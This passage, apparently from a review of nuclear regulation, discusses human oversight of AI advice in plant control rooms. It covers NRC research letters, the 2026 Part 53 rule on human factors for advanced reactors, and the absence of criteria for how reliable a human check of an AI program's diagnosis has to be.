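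Bye reaches a similar conclusion about control rooms, where he would not allow AI to influence the plant without human oversight, and he asks whether oversight is possible "without human insight." He is more optimistic about methods, and thinks existing human reliability analysis can still be used because most modern methods start from the person's task, whatever technology is involved. That is plausible for the structure of the analysis, but an analyst would still need a probability that operators notice believable but wrong advice from a program that is nearly always right, and there are no good data for this.

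The NRC is shifting its research toward how the role of operators is changing. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) provides review guidance on how faults in digital systems affect operators. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include one on remote operation and one on autonomous operation. A third, on dividing tasks between people and machines, had no publication date as of August.

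Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, describe the new Part 53 rule for advanced reactors, which the NRC finalized in 2026. The rule requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people support safety functions. It also distinguishes plants that need operators to act in an accident from plants that can rely on their own systems. Plants of the second kind might not need credit for a human check.

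None of these publications credits a human check of AI advice or specifies how reliable one would have to be. Morrow and Hughes Green of the NRC report that the agency is updating its guidance for reviewing changes to important human actions. Replacing an operator's own diagnosis with a check of a program's diagnosis would arguably be such a change, so the new guidance would be a natural place to set criteria.
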